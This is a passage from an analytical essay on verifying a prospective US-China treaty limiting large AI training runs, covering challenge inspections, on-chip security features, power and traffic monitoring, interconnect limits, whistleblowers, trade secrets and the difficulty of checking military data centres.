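A foreign government could make far fewer visits. The draft treaty provides for regular inspections of declared sites and "challenge inspections" of suspected ones, with at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year. If the sites for these were chosen at random, the chance of finding one of the five violators would be under 10%, so challenge inspections only make sense when satellite images or informants have already pointed to a building. The host government must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

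A bigger problem is that the draft treaty requires a consensus of its Executive Council for a challenge inspection, and the council's first two members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore veto inspections on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the other side could threaten to leave the treaty, but a government would still be most likely to block an inspection when it had something to hide.

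Cameras and seals can cover the time between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites around the world and more than 23,000 seals, which show if anyone has opened a container or moved equipment. An agency could use both in a data centre to check that counted chips stay in the hall. It would matter who held the footage, since the officials who put cotton in Xi'an's air monitor had someone delete the recordings.

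### Knowing what the chips are doing

The checks described so far can help find chips, but enforcing a rule about training runs also requires measuring what the chips do. The draft treaty's article on chip use lists the options: on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, security features in the chips, the operator's declarations, and repeating some of the declared work to see if the results match. If these can't provide enough certainty, the draft requires the chips to be switched off, which is expensive but can be confirmed with a simple power reading.

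Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate "layers" of verification, three that are technical and three that depend on people. Each layer could in principle do all four jobs.

The first technical layer uses *security features inside the chip*. A chip could sign a record of each job, stating which program and data produced a model, and protect the record from later changes. A limited version exists as open-source software. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced a related feature, Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. But researchers keep finding ways around such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024.

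The chip's manufacturer controls this measurement, which is a serious obstacle to a treaty. Washington would worry that Huawei had designed its chips to falsify the measurement, and Beijing would suspect Nvidia of the same. Baker and colleagues designed their system on the assumption that a state could get chip designers, factories, cloud companies and users to cheat together.

If Beijing had Huawei's chips report their use directly to a ministry, a city-owned computing centre that wanted to hide its use would have to defeat the reporting feature on its own, probably with staff who had never tried anything like it. Even an imperfect feature might therefore be enough, and I think Beijing could use on-chip reporting to monitor its own cities years before a foreign government could rely on it. The main risk is that Huawei sells chips to those same cities and, like the companies that maintained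 China's air monitors, may not want to expose a good customer.

The other two technical layers use devices attached to the chips, which both governments could take apart and examine. One type of device would copy a sample of the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared job. This would work best if it covered all the traffic, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the equipment that connects the chips. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip. They think engineers could develop and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

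The other type would measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals to estimate how much computing the chips had done. A verifier would subtract the work the operator had declared to look for undeclared work. To check the declarations, the verifier would rerun random pieces of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trusted. The estimates are imprecise, and if the sensors could be wrong by 5%, an operator with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, about a sixth of the example run. Covering every AI chip in the world's data centres would also take millions of devices.

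A simpler idea is to make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users, but not the constant exchange of updates in classic training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and existing equipment would need only small changes. But newer training methods based on generated text may need less of this exchange, so the limit would have to be tested against them before anyone relied on it.

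The three personnel layers are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, all of which exist today. They rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, without counting most of the people who built and ran the data centres. The number of people involved may fall as AI does more of the work.

Whistleblowers would be especially useful against local collusion, since an engineer can report to Beijing without going through city officials. Beijing could offer a reward and a job elsewhere. Reporting to a foreign government is much more dangerous. The draft treaty would ban retaliation and offer asylum, but an engineer in Wuhan would have to believe that China would honour the ban or that their family could leave in time.

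### Secrets, intrusion and military sites

Companies and governments would have good reasons to refuse many of these checks. A developer's model and training methods may be worth billions, and an inspector who copied them would be stealing the result of the whole training run. Shanghai's rule against sharing census data suggests that Beijing considers even a count of chips sensitive.

Baker and colleagues reply that a verifier can learn whether a rule has been kept without learning much else. They propose a shared computer for which the verifier supplies and guards the machines, while the inspected side guards the building and controls what leaves it. The developer's data goes in, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. On disclosing the locations of data centres, they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were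 based, information that was at least as sensitive.

I find the reply convincing for locations and chip counts, but less so for workloads. Nobody has yet shown that the shared computer would resist a determined intelligence agency. Inspectors who get an unclear answer will also want to ask more questions, and each answer reveals a little more information.

A separate objection is that a system that tracks every computation would give a government a great deal of power over its own citizens. Baker and colleagues would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would leave hobbyists, universities and most businesses alone. The draft treaty sets a much lower limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Its supporters can answer that a high limit would be useless once dangerous models needed fewer chips, but a low limit means more surveillance. Some designs also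 include a remote off switch. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use, so that no single government could shut down a rival's data centres. This wouldn't protect a Chinese company from its own government if the system was purely domestic.

Military sites are the hardest to check, because no army wants foreign inspectors in its computer rooms and a secret training run would be safest there. The draft treaty allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, using more automatic equipment and giving foreigners less access. Scher and colleagues concede that other members might see this as unfair. Lighter checks could also encourage a government to relabel a civilian cluster as a military one.

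Inspectors could check a military data centre from outside. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of certain factories, where they could weigh vehicles and in some cases X-ray them, but not go in. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips that entered and measure the power supply at the fence. If the site could hold only 1,000 chips, it would take nearly eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and nobody would need to know what the army was computing. A military site with 32,000 chips would need checks on the computing itself. Local officials would hardly matter there, because the cluster would belong to the central government that had signed the treaty.
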